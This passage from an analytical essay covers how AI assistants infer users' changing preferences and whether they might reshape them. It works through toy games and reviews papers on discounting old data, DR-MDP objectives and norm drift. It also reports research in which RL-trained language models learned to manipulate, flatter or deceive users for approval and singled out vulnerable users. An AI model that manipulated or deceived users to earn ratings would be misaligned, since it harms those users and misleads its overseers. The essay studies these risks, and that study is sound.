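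A simple fix is for the AI to assume a small chance that her rewards change from one week to the next. If that chance is 2 per cent, the odds in favour of her old rewards can't exceed 49 to 1 at the start of any week, however long the record, and the AI catches up in about four weeks. Three picks of commentary in a row are then enough for the AI to conclude that she has changed, but someone who still preferred the table would make three such picks in a row about 2 per cent of the time. The right chance to assume depends on how often people change, which the AI doesn't know.

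### Lag against noise

Preferences can also drift a little at a time. Suppose the number of sentences of commentary she wants rises by 0.05 a week, and her weekly requests vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 1. The AI estimates what she wants now by averaging her last *n* requests. Averaging reduces the random part of the squared error to 1/*n*. But the requests in the average are (*n* − 1)/2 weeks old on average, so the estimate lags behind by 0.025(*n* − 1). The expected squared error is

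1/*n* + (0.025(*n* − 1))².

| Weeks averaged | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.13 | 6.14 |

These figures are also illustrative rather than measured. The best window is about 10 weeks, and a window longer than 40 weeks is worse than using only last week's request. If the preference were fixed, more data would always help. If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be about 43 weeks, so a designer can't choose a good window without a rough idea of how fast people's preferences change.

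The same trade-off appears in formal guarantees, which usually limit a learner's regret, the total by which it falls short of the best possible choices. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) gives a limit with two parts: the window length multiplied by the total change in preferences, and an estimation error that shrinks as the window grows. The problem also arises when machines change. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated pendulum lost half its maximum available force partway through training. A learner that assumed fixed dynamics kept adding regret at a steady rate, while learners that restarted or used a window adapted.

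*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a moving average instead of a window. In its simulations, each assistant's model of its user moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values at every step. If the values drift by 0.05 a step, the model ends up 0.05/λ behind, which is 0.5 when λ is 0.1 and 5 when λ is 0.01. The simulations make a high λ look better than it would be in practice, because the simulated assistants observe the user's values without error. Real assistants have to average over noisy behaviour, and with a high λ the average depends mostly on the last few observations.

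### How a convention hides a preference

In these examples, her choices depended only on her tastes, but in the A/B game they also depend on what she expects the AI to do. A person who always gives her best response goes on playing A after the shift, while one who follows the noisy-choice formula sometimes plays B. She now likes B four times as much as A, but if she is 90 per cent sure the AI will play A, her average payoffs are 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. With β equal to 1, she still makes the choice that suits her old preference with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62 per cent.

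Suppose two AI systems are watching her. The first assumes that each choice directly shows her taste, while the second takes her expectation into account.

| How the AI reads her choices | Chance of A under the old rewards | Chance of A under the new rewards |
|---|---|---|
| As taste alone | 0.7311 | 0.0474 |
| As taste plus a 0.9 expectation of A | 0.9241 | 0.6225 |

For the first AI, each A adds about 2.735 nats for the old rewards and each B takes away about 1.265. She really plays A with probability 0.6225, so the average change per round is

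0.6225 × 2.735 − 0.3775 × 1.265 ≈ 1.23 nats

in favour of the old rewards. After ten rounds, the AI would typically give odds of about 200,000 to 1 for a preference she no longer has. A shorter window wouldn't help, because even her latest choices point the wrong way.

The second AI expects plenty of As from her whatever she wants. Each A counts only about 0.395 nats for the old rewards, while each B counts about 1.605 for the new. The average change is

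0.3775 × 1.605 − 0.6225 × 0.395 ≈ 0.36 nats

in favour of the new rewards, or odds of about 37 to 1 after ten rounds. This is a third of what it would learn if she could simply take the summary she wanted. The more reliably she plays her best response, the less it learns. At a sensitivity of 10 she plays A more than 99 per cent of the time, and the gain falls to about 0.13 nats a round.

This arithmetic is an illustration, not a published result. It makes the second AI look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the AI knows her expectation and sensitivity exactly. A real AI would have to infer both from the same choices.

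### Several explanations for the same choices

Before the shift, she would have played A about 92 per cent of the time. Suppose the AI sees that rate fall to 62 per cent. A change in her preferences would explain the drop, but so would other changes.

| What has changed | Rewards for A and B | Her expectation of A | Her sensitivity | How often she plays A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 and 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 92% |
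| Her preferences | 1 and 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 62% |
| Her beliefs about the AI | 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| Her skill | 3 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 62% |

If her beliefs have changed, she still wants the table but no longer trusts the AI to produce it. If her skill has changed, perhaps because a redesigned menu confuses her, she picks the wrong option more often. Either change would produce the same choice frequencies as a new preference, so the AI could watch her for years without learning which explanation is right. The convention may also have changed. If she now uses "the short one" to mean a single page with commentary, a log in which the phrase is coded as A will record choices she didn't make.

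Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. Behaviour depends on both what someone wants and how they go about getting it, and no amount of observation can separate the two uniquely. They showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it can't rule out false explanations that would lead the AI to serve the person very badly. They concluded that the AI needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. The noisy-choice formula includes one such assumption, that every departure from the best option is a random slip.

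In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that current techniques generally model a person with one static reward function. Their alternative lets θ change over time, sometimes because of the AI's own actions. But they define θ as the person's whole "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The AI can therefore represent a change in θ without identifying which row of the table the change belongs to.

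This ambiguity appears in real data. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each over up to two weeks. In two groups that made up nearly half the sample, people tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should give more weight to their earlier choices, or working out what they really thought, in which case it should give more weight to the later ones. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which from the choices.

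They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 least consistent participants, in three of the four tests, the models' errors grew with the number of choices since training. This is what we would expect if people's ways of deciding were drifting, and it is hard to explain as constant noise. But it doesn't show that their moral views had changed, and we may learn little from two weeks of hypothetical choices by laypeople about the habits of someone who has used an assistant for a year.

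Guarantees of low regret don't resolve the ambiguity either. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that learns to write personalised summaries of reviews. It proves that the system's average regret has an upper limit that falls towards zero when preferences are stable, but cautions that the analysis "does not establish recovery of the true preferences". A system can predict someone's reactions well while being wrong about what she wants, and the error may show only when her circumstances change.

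### Giving old evidence less weight

The most direct remedy is to give older evidence less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) does this by adapting direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely. The adapted method multiplies each comparison's influence by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every time step since someone made the comparison. In many of the experiments γ was 0.95, which halves a comparison's influence every 13 or 14 steps.

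They also proved how far the trained model can fall short of the best model for current preferences. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

*d* × *B*^(1/2) × *n*^(−1/4),

where *d* is the number of features that describe an answer, *B* limits the total drift and *n* is the number of comparisons. With fixed preferences, standard methods achieve *n*^(−1/2). To halve the limit, a developer needs 4 times as much data when preferences are fixed but 16 times as much when they drift.

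The proof assumes that the developer knows *B* in advance, that every time step supplies some comparisons, and that the model has a simple mathematical form. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee if preferences move by the same amount every week, because *B* then grows in proportion to *n* and the limit rises as the data accumulate. The method may still work well in that case. For the guarantee to be useful, *B* has to grow more slowly than the square root of *n*, which means that preferences must settle down or change only rarely.

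Son and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 2, an open language model, with simulated drift. In one test, they labelled the early comparisons with one automatic scoring model and the later ones with another. When the switch came late, ordinary training mostly learned the old labels, and the discounted version was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. In another test, they gradually changed the answers to opinion questions from typical American ones to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted version stayed above 60 per cent accuracy, compared with around 55 for ordinary training. When nothing changed, it did no worse than ordinary training. These results show that the method can track a change that researchers put into the data, but the experiments did not test it on people whose preferences changed. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a similar decay inside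 long conversations, where something the user said earlier may no longer be true.

Fading also makes the AI forget what hasn't changed. Someone who starts wanting commentary probably still wants the figures by region. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system designed to forget selectively. It chooses which of several language-model answers to show a user, predicts her rating, and tracks its certainty about each direction in its space of learned features. If the rating differs from the prediction by more than expected, the system becomes less certain in the direction where the mistake occurred and leaves the rest alone. The paper estimates that if 5 of 128 directions have changed, forgetting everything equally creates about 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary, assuming the system was about equally certain in every direction.

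The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. To simulate a preference shift, they inverted the ratings of half the users, so that the best answer became the worst. On a scale from 0 to 1, PEARL scored an average rating of 0.641. A system that learned from new ratings but never explored scored 0.601, and the best system with a fixed window scored 0.560. When the researchers inverted the ratings of three quarters of the users, a model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than picking answers at random. With no inversion, PEARL scored 0.681 and the system that never explored scored 0.684.

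The test doesn't match the motivation very well. Reversing all of a user's ratings also reverses her taste for accuracy, so the experiment includes only users who change completely and users who don't change at all. The main guarantee is also weak at this scale. By Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's own estimate, it allows a loss of roughly 215 points for each changed user over about 33 interactions, but a user can lose at most 1 point per interaction, or about 33 in total.

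Retraining the language model itself can have side effects too. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examined models that learned one set of preferences after another. The later training sometimes damaged what the model had learned earlier, sometimes left it unchanged and sometimes improved it. The result depended on how the two goals were related, how strong each training signal was and which goal came first.

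### Watching for a change

Instead of always forgetting, an AI can keep its whole record until something suggests that she has changed. It is hard to decide how big a surprise the AI should act on. In the A/B game, someone with the old rewards plays B about 8 per cent of the time, and someone with the new rewards plays it about 38 per cent of the time.

| The AI concludes that she has changed after | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to notice a real change |
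|---|---|---|
| One B | 13 weeks | Under 3 weeks |
| Two Bs in a row | 187 weeks | About 10 weeks |

Neither rule is right for everyone. A false alarm every 13 weeks would be very annoying if it made the assistant forget her other preferences, but trivial if it only led to a quick question.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that after some users' preferences flip, a model that never updates keeps losing at a constant rate. They also prove that no fixed amount of exploration is best both for users who change and for users who don't, because unnecessary exploration adds to the loss. Their system therefore explores more for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors, which reaches at least half its new level after one surprising interaction.

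That speed depends on the assistant making a prediction error it can detect. PEARL gets a rating for every answer it shows, so a user who no longer likes bare tables will give the next one a low score. An assistant that sees only requests gets no such rating. If the user keeps asking for "the short one" because she expects a table, the assistant predicts her next request correctly and has no error to learn from.

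### Asking, and breaking the habit on purpose

The AI can also ask the user what she wants. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that keeps written notes on each user, asks questions when the notes don't settle what to do, and revises them when the user corrects it. Asking works well when the agent knows it is unsure. If each question has four equally likely answers, two questions cut the chance of error to about one sixteenth. But an agent with an old note that reads "likes Coke" isn't unsure, so it brings a Coke without asking, even if the user's preference has changed. Liang and colleagues call such an agent "confidently wrong".

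In theory, corrections solve this problem. If preferences switch at most *K* times, an agent that updates after its first mistake following each switch makes at most about *K* mistakes in unambiguous situations, however long it runs. An agent that never uses corrections makes mistakes in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof assumes that feedback reveals the right action and that one correction is enough, which can be optimistic. In Liang and colleagues' example, a user who turns down a Coke may have changed her favourite drink, or may just prefer tea when she is sleepy. An agent that learns from corrections also needs users to make them. If a user quietly types in the commentary herself each Friday, the agent's notes stay as they are.

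The last option is for the AI to depart from the habit deliberately by playing B one week. If her rewards have changed, this raises the expected payoff that week from 0.62 to 1.51, since she plays B 38 per cent of the time and a match on B is worth 4. If they haven't, it lowers the payoff from 2.77 to 0.15. On that week's points alone, the experiment is worthwhile only if the AI already puts the chance that she has changed above about 75 per cent. The threshold is lower if many weeks remain in which to use what it learns.

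A gentler test is to prepare both summaries and let her take one, so that her choice no longer depends on what she expects the AI to do. The three explanations in the earlier table then predict different choices. She takes the bare table 5 per cent of the time if her preferences have changed, 73 per cent if only her beliefs have, and 55 per cent if she has become less careful. If she picks the commentary once, that favours a new preference over a new belief by about 3.5 to 1, and over carelessness by about 2 to 1. These predictions still rest on the noisy-choice formula, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to them. She also has to look at two summaries, and if the AI did this every Friday she would lose most of the time that the short phrase was saving her.

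## Which preferences to serve when the AI can change them

An AI can cause a person's preferences to change, as well as notice when they change by themselves. Suppose the assistant adds commentary every Friday while she still prefers the bare table. She goes along with it, and after five weeks she has come to like it. Under her old rewards, a match on commentary is worth 2 points and a match on the table is worth 3, so she gets 1 point a week less for those five weeks. Under her new rewards, a match on commentary is worth 4, so she then gets 1 point a week more than she used to get from the table. An AI that adds up her rewards over more than ten weeks therefore does better by changing her preference than by serving it.

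This would be true even if the AI always knew exactly what she wanted. The change was a mistake by her old rewards and an improvement by her new ones, so the AI can't decide which to go by just by measuring her preferences more accurately.

### A model with more than one reward function

Carroll and colleagues built a model for such cases, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, the world is in some state at each step, the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. One fixed reward function scores every step. A DR-MDP has five parts:

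- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *A*, the actions open to the AI
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), a separate reward function for each θ

A single action can therefore change both the world and the person. Any of the reward functions can also score any step, so her old reward function can score a week when she already has the new one.

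A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when *R*θ scores every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. The Friday summary is normatively ambiguous because always preparing the table is best under her old rewards and always adding commentary is best under her new ones.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing. A person's preferences would still develop without the AI, perhaps partly by chance, and a policy influences her if it changes the probability of any path they might take. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences her, even if the influence is only a side effect. For example, an objective that rewards an AI only for behaving randomly would create an influence incentive if random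 behaviour happened to change people's tastes.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he is a conspiracy theorist in the next round. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. His rewards depend on which state he is in.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
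| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, scoring each round by the preferences he has in that round. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 points because natural Bob hates it, but each later one scores 100 because by then he wants more.

| Rounds | Total if the AI always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
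|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob gives the AI a higher total score once it counts more than two rounds. But if Bob's natural preferences were used to score all ten rounds, showing him conspiracy theories would total −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues use a second story to challenge the view that only natural Bob's opinion should count because the AI created the other one. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the first nudge, but once she has energy she wants the nudges to continue, even at times when she is tired. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, but the rewards in the two cases are exactly the same, so no rule that uses only the rewards can treat them differently.

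### Why changing the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem

Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the arithmetic. It covers a finite world with two reward functions, no chance events, and a change in the person that can't be undone. Suppose her long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the AI could achieve without it. Then every policy that maximises her moment-by-moment rewards will change her if the planning horizon (the number of steps whose rewards the AI counts) is long enough.

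The idea of the proof is that if the AI loses *C* points once to change someone's preferences, and the change then earns *g* extra points a step, influence raises the total score when more than about *C*/*g* steps remain. The proof doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the AI stops, but the same reasoning applies as long as the AI keeps going.

This seems to favour short horizons. An AI that plans ten steps ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes twenty steps, and it may not have time to make up the reward it loses on one that takes five. But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does. In another of the examples, a recommender system (software that chooses what to show a user) can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first but disillusions the user, so everything the system shows afterwards earns less. A system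 that counts only the next step's reward chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They add that a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile for a system to encourage addiction.

As the horizon lengthens, the better choice can switch more than once between influence and doing nothing. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. The AI can't stop once it has begun. Influence is the better choice for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

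Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system plans. If a recommender picks each video by how much it will add to the user's total watch time, its predictions depend on what it will show next, even though it chooses only one video at a time. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining such a system on the results of its own choices will, if its predictions are accurate enough, lead to the same policy as planning for the whole session.

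*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises developers for relying on immediate ratings and argues for training that accounts for long-term well-being, including people's thinking skills, relationships, feelings and sense of agency. Such training would help with harms like clickbait. But a system trained to improve people's long-term reports of well-being would have more time to change how they judge their own lives, so developers would still have to decide which changes count as improvements.

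### Eight objectives compared

The hard part of solving a DR-MDP is choosing the objective. Once the developer has chosen one, the DR-MDP becomes an ordinary planning problem, with the history of the interaction added to the state. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which preferences are used to score each step.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Motivation | How it fails |
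|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Total reward, scoring each moment by the preferences the person has then | The person living through a moment should judge it | Creating preferences that are easier to satisfy can pay |
| Final reward | Total reward, scoring everything by the preferences the person ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI can do anything that people will approve of afterwards |
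| Initial reward | Total reward, scoring everything by the preferences the person starts with | An AI that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them | It can stop people changing their minds, or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | Total reward, scoring each moment by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | People can develop at their own pace | It can't help people improve on that development, and can still influence them |
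| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only among policies that leave preferences to develop as they would without the AI | This rules out influence directly | Often little is left except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The reward from the next step only, by current preferences | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | It can still choose clickbait, and it is less capable |
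| Privileged reward | Total reward, scoring everything by one reward function chosen as correct | Some preferences deserve more authority than others | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may lead the person away from it |
| Pareto-efficient with unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | No single total: the AI must do at least as well as doing nothing by every reachable reward function, and leave no further gain that costs none of them anything | No version of the person is worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

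Existing training methods don't account for changing preferences, so they match these objectives only roughly. A recommender that learns from clicks is closest to real-time reward, because people click on what they want at the time. Training a language model on human ratings can resemble final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it. The model can then get higher ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information. If each answer counts as a separate task, the same training looks more like myopic reward.

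Taylor, another character in the paper, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The case is normatively ambiguous because Taylor as a future cook would prefer cooking, and as a future teacher would prefer teaching. But both future selves and the undecided Taylor agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career. In Bob's case there is no such agreement, so the AI must do nothing.

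Tomašev and colleagues cite another possibility, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of past, present and future values. Suppose we add Bob's two reward functions, with a weight of *w* on his natural preferences. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores 100 − 200*w* a round, and doing nothing scores 110*w* − 100. The AI leaves him alone only if *w* is above about 0.65, so with equal weights it would make him a conspiracy theorist. We could exclude the conspiracy theorist's preferences because Bob won't have them if the AI does nothing, but the same rule would exclude the energetic Diana's.

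### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Initial reward is perhaps the most natural of the eight objectives for an assistant, since it means doing what the user asked for. But it can cause lock-in, in which the AI keeps the user's preferences from changing.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences. An AI that maximises initial reward shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he loses interest by chance, it tries to renew that interest, because it still scores everything by his original preferences. Measuring his preferences again every few months doesn't necessarily help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, the new measurements will show the same preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot. If it learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy thoughts, it may keep encouraging those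 thoughts when he might otherwise have begun to question them.

Lock-in can also happen between partners who share a task. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot playing Overcooked, a game in which players cook and serve soup together. The person enjoys a job more each time she does it, but at first she likes only serving soup. She is about to drop an onion into a pot, which would help the team's score. A robot that maximises her initial reward blocks her, because she might come to like handling onions and spend less time on what she originally wanted. A robot that maximises real-time reward blocks the plates until she starts to enjoy the onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who likes onions has more chances to do a job she enjoys.

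The same objective can also lead an AI to change the preferences it is supposed to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. The best policy by his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one, although every further step scores −10 by his later preferences. The AI gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences itself, but it can't make him a poet without causing that change.

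Natural-shift reward has the same result, because without the AI Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Under real-time reward, the AI leaves Derek alone, but it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Among the objectives that don't need somebody to name the right preferences in advance, only constrained reward and ParetoUD avoid both outcomes, and both do so by having the AI do nothing.

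### Objections and replies

Much of the argument depends on a do-nothing baseline, which isn't always clear. If the Friday assistant stopped working, its user might write the summary herself, ask a colleague or buy a rival product, and each could affect her taste differently. Even in the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They argue that the baseline is still useful for analysis, that other researchers have found ways to approximate it, and that developers should be especially careful where it is hard to define. This is a reasonable defence of using the baseline to think about influence, but it is less convincing for constrained reward and ParetoUD, where a different baseline could produce a different policy.

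The examples are also very simple, and their numbers are invented, though changing the numbers can matter less than one might expect. If natural Bob's first loss were 1,000 points instead of 100, influence would still be worthwhile from the thirteenth round. Carroll and colleagues say the examples only need to show that each objective can fail, and they call for work with human data. The examples do show that each objective can fail, but not how often this would happen with real people.

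Carroll and colleagues argue that the case for maximising real-time reward assumes we can compare points between different versions of a person and add them up. Bob may get 100 points a round as a conspiracy theorist, but concluding that it's good for him to become one relies on that assumption. Natural Bob could object that he loses a million points, and the conspiracy theorist could then claim to gain two million. Bob's choices wouldn't show who is right, because in the noisy-choice formula only the difference between two rewards affects what someone picks. A woman with rewards of 1 and 4 makes the same choices as a woman with rewards of 11 and 14, but an AI that maximises real-time reward has a much stronger reason to create the second woman.

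One persuasive case against maximizing real-time reward is an example with two states, in both of which the person prefers the AI to do nothing. In the first state, doing nothing earns 5 points and influencing her earns 0. In the second, doing nothing earns 25 and influencing her earns 20, but she stays in that state only while the AI keeps influencing her. An AI that maximizes her total reward influences her at every step but the last, even though she would object in both states. This is a problem even for people willing to let current preferences decide everything.

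Some influence is welcome. Students want teachers to change what they understand and enjoy, and people go to therapy in order to change. Carroll and colleagues agree, and designed ParetoUD partly for this reason. But a student who resents mathematics at first may give every lesson a low score, which would be enough for ParetoUD to rule the lessons out. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that a DR-MDP can't directly represent a wish to become a different sort of person, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world, not changes from one reward function to another. For example, it can't directly represent the wish of a student who hates practising the piano to become someone who enjoys it.

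### Systems that learned to influence simulated users

Carroll and other colleagues had earlier studied recommender systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In simulations, they estimated users' preferences and how those preferences changed, using only the users' histories and an assumed noisy-choice formula. The DR-MDP paper cites this work for the argument that a recommender can gain by moving users towards preferences that earn it more reward later. It also notes that we don't yet know whether recommenders in real use learn harmful strategies of this kind.

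In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Simulated users supplied the reward by approving or disapproving of the models' answers. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately.

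This kind of targeting is hard to detect by sampling. A developer who checked 50 conversations with randomly chosen users would have about a 36 per cent chance of finding no vulnerable users. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour when some users are easy to exploit, but not how many real people are, because the researchers set that proportion in the experiment. A good rating also doesn't prove that the user's preferences changed. She may have believed something false, or approved because the model flattered her, as released chatbots sometimes do.

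Experiments with people give better evidence that AI systems can change minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite two. In Costello and colleagues (2024), short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, given basic demographic information about the other person, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. Both experiments tested persuasion directly, whereas the simulations concern systems that learn to influence people because it improves the systems' ratings. In the conspiracy experiment, the influence also ran in the opposite direction from Bob's story, and many people would welcome it.

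### Regulating influence instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that if AI systems are bound to affect what people want, developers should limit how the systems do it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and model the person's beliefs separately, whereas Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs and preferences in θ. Kanwal and Tran also separate what the AI does from how designers present it, since a menu or a default setting can change people too.

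In their proposal, the AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to five conditions. The AI shouldn't create lasting conflict between her different kinds of preference. Looking back at the end, she should endorse what happened. Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline policy. The factual errors behind her preferences shouldn't grow. The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

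They write the limit on influence as a formula. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between her average preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline. The policy is acceptable only if

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every step,

where *B* is a total budget and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time. The baseline doesn't have to be an AI that does nothing. For an educational system, they suggest comparing it with a human tutor, which would permit ordinary teaching.

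The formula has some odd consequences. Because it adds up the gap at every step, a lasting change keeps using up the budget. If *B* is 1 and a lesson permanently moves someone's preferences by 0.1, the budget runs out after ten weeks even if the AI does nothing more, while a manipulation of the same size that wears off in a week uses only a tenth of it. The formula also compares averages, so it would register no influence if an AI pushed a user's politics left or right with equal probability and the average stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues' definition would register this influence because it compares the probabilities of the different paths.

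Requiring that people endorse the result in hindsight has the same problem as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what the AI did to him. The other conditions might still protect him, since the AI would be increasing his factual errors if the theories are false. But when a case involves only taste or values, most of the protection would have to come from the limit on influence, which depends on the choice of baseline.

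Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open, along with how to measure distance and how large the budget should be. They say their proposal is not a complete solution. They also accept that comparing the AI with no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because some intervention may then be needed. They rightly criticize ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, but Taylor's case contradicts their claim that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always passes the desirability test, which only requires an option to be no worse than inaction, but it fails the efficiency test when every version of the person would prefer something else.

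### Following social norms as they change

Tomašev and colleagues worry more that an AI will hold people's values back than that it will push them somewhere new. In their simulations, 1,000 people each have a personal assistant, and their values change through random exploration and the influence of their neighbours' values, the assistant, and a changing social environment. The assistant pulls its user towards its estimate of her values, which is always slightly out of date, so it pulls her towards values she held in the past.

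For a single user, the equations are

d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)
d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*),

where *V* stands for her values, *M* for the assistant's model of them and *E* for the values that suit the current environment. The strength of the assistant's pull is α, the rate at which she learns from her surroundings is *w*, and λ is the assistant's adaptation rate. If the environment moves at a steady speed *v*, she ends up behind it by

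*v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*).

The next table shows the results of these equations with the paper's default values for the other settings (λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05, *v* = 0.002). The last column gives the time she needs to close half of the gap after a single sudden change in the environment, if she and the assistant both matched the environment before the change.

| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | How far she lags behind | Steps to close half the gap |
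|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 80 |

She probably won't notice. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its estimate of their values is wrong, but the gap between her values and that estimate is only *v*/λ, or 0.02, however strong the pull is. At the default settings, she keeps using the assistant more than 99 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the person and the assistant agree with each other while both lag behind changes in the world. The trap resembles the A/B habit that survived a preference shift, except that here the habit also slows the change in what she wants.

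The paper recommends assistants that adapt. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 would cut her lag at the strongest pull in the table from 0.24 to 0.06. But the simulations make fast adaptation look easier than it is, as the previous section noted. The paper also proves that, in the single-user model with a steadily moving environment, any increase in α makes the outcome worse, so the best assistant has almost no influence.

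That conclusion follows largely from how the model works. The assistant can pull its user only towards her past, never towards something she would benefit from learning, so its influence can hardly help her in a changing world. The simulated assistants also don't try to earn approval, so they have no reason to create preferences that are easy to satisfy. We therefore can't use the model to predict how adaptive assistants that do seek approval would behave.

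One of the simulations may also make lock-in look more permanent than it is. After an extreme shock, people with strongly aligned assistants (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted for the remaining 120 steps of the 150-step run, and Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped. But in the single-user equations, the gap always closes eventually, and closing half of it takes about 80 steps. The run was therefore too short to distinguish a trap from a slow recovery.

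A more basic objection is that the model assumes some set of values suits the current environment best, and counts people as worse off the further they are from it. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making a moral claim, and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. But an assistant designed to help people keep up with changing norms would need to know which changes they should resist. If a society were becoming more cruel, an assistant that held its user to her old values would be better, even though she would score worse in this model.

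## Experiments in games with known payoffs

In a laboratory game, researchers can avoid the problem of changing preferences by giving each player a score to aim for. They can then calculate the equilibria in advance and see whether people reach them, provided the players are trying to score well.

### Shrinking a bar while a hidden machine adapts

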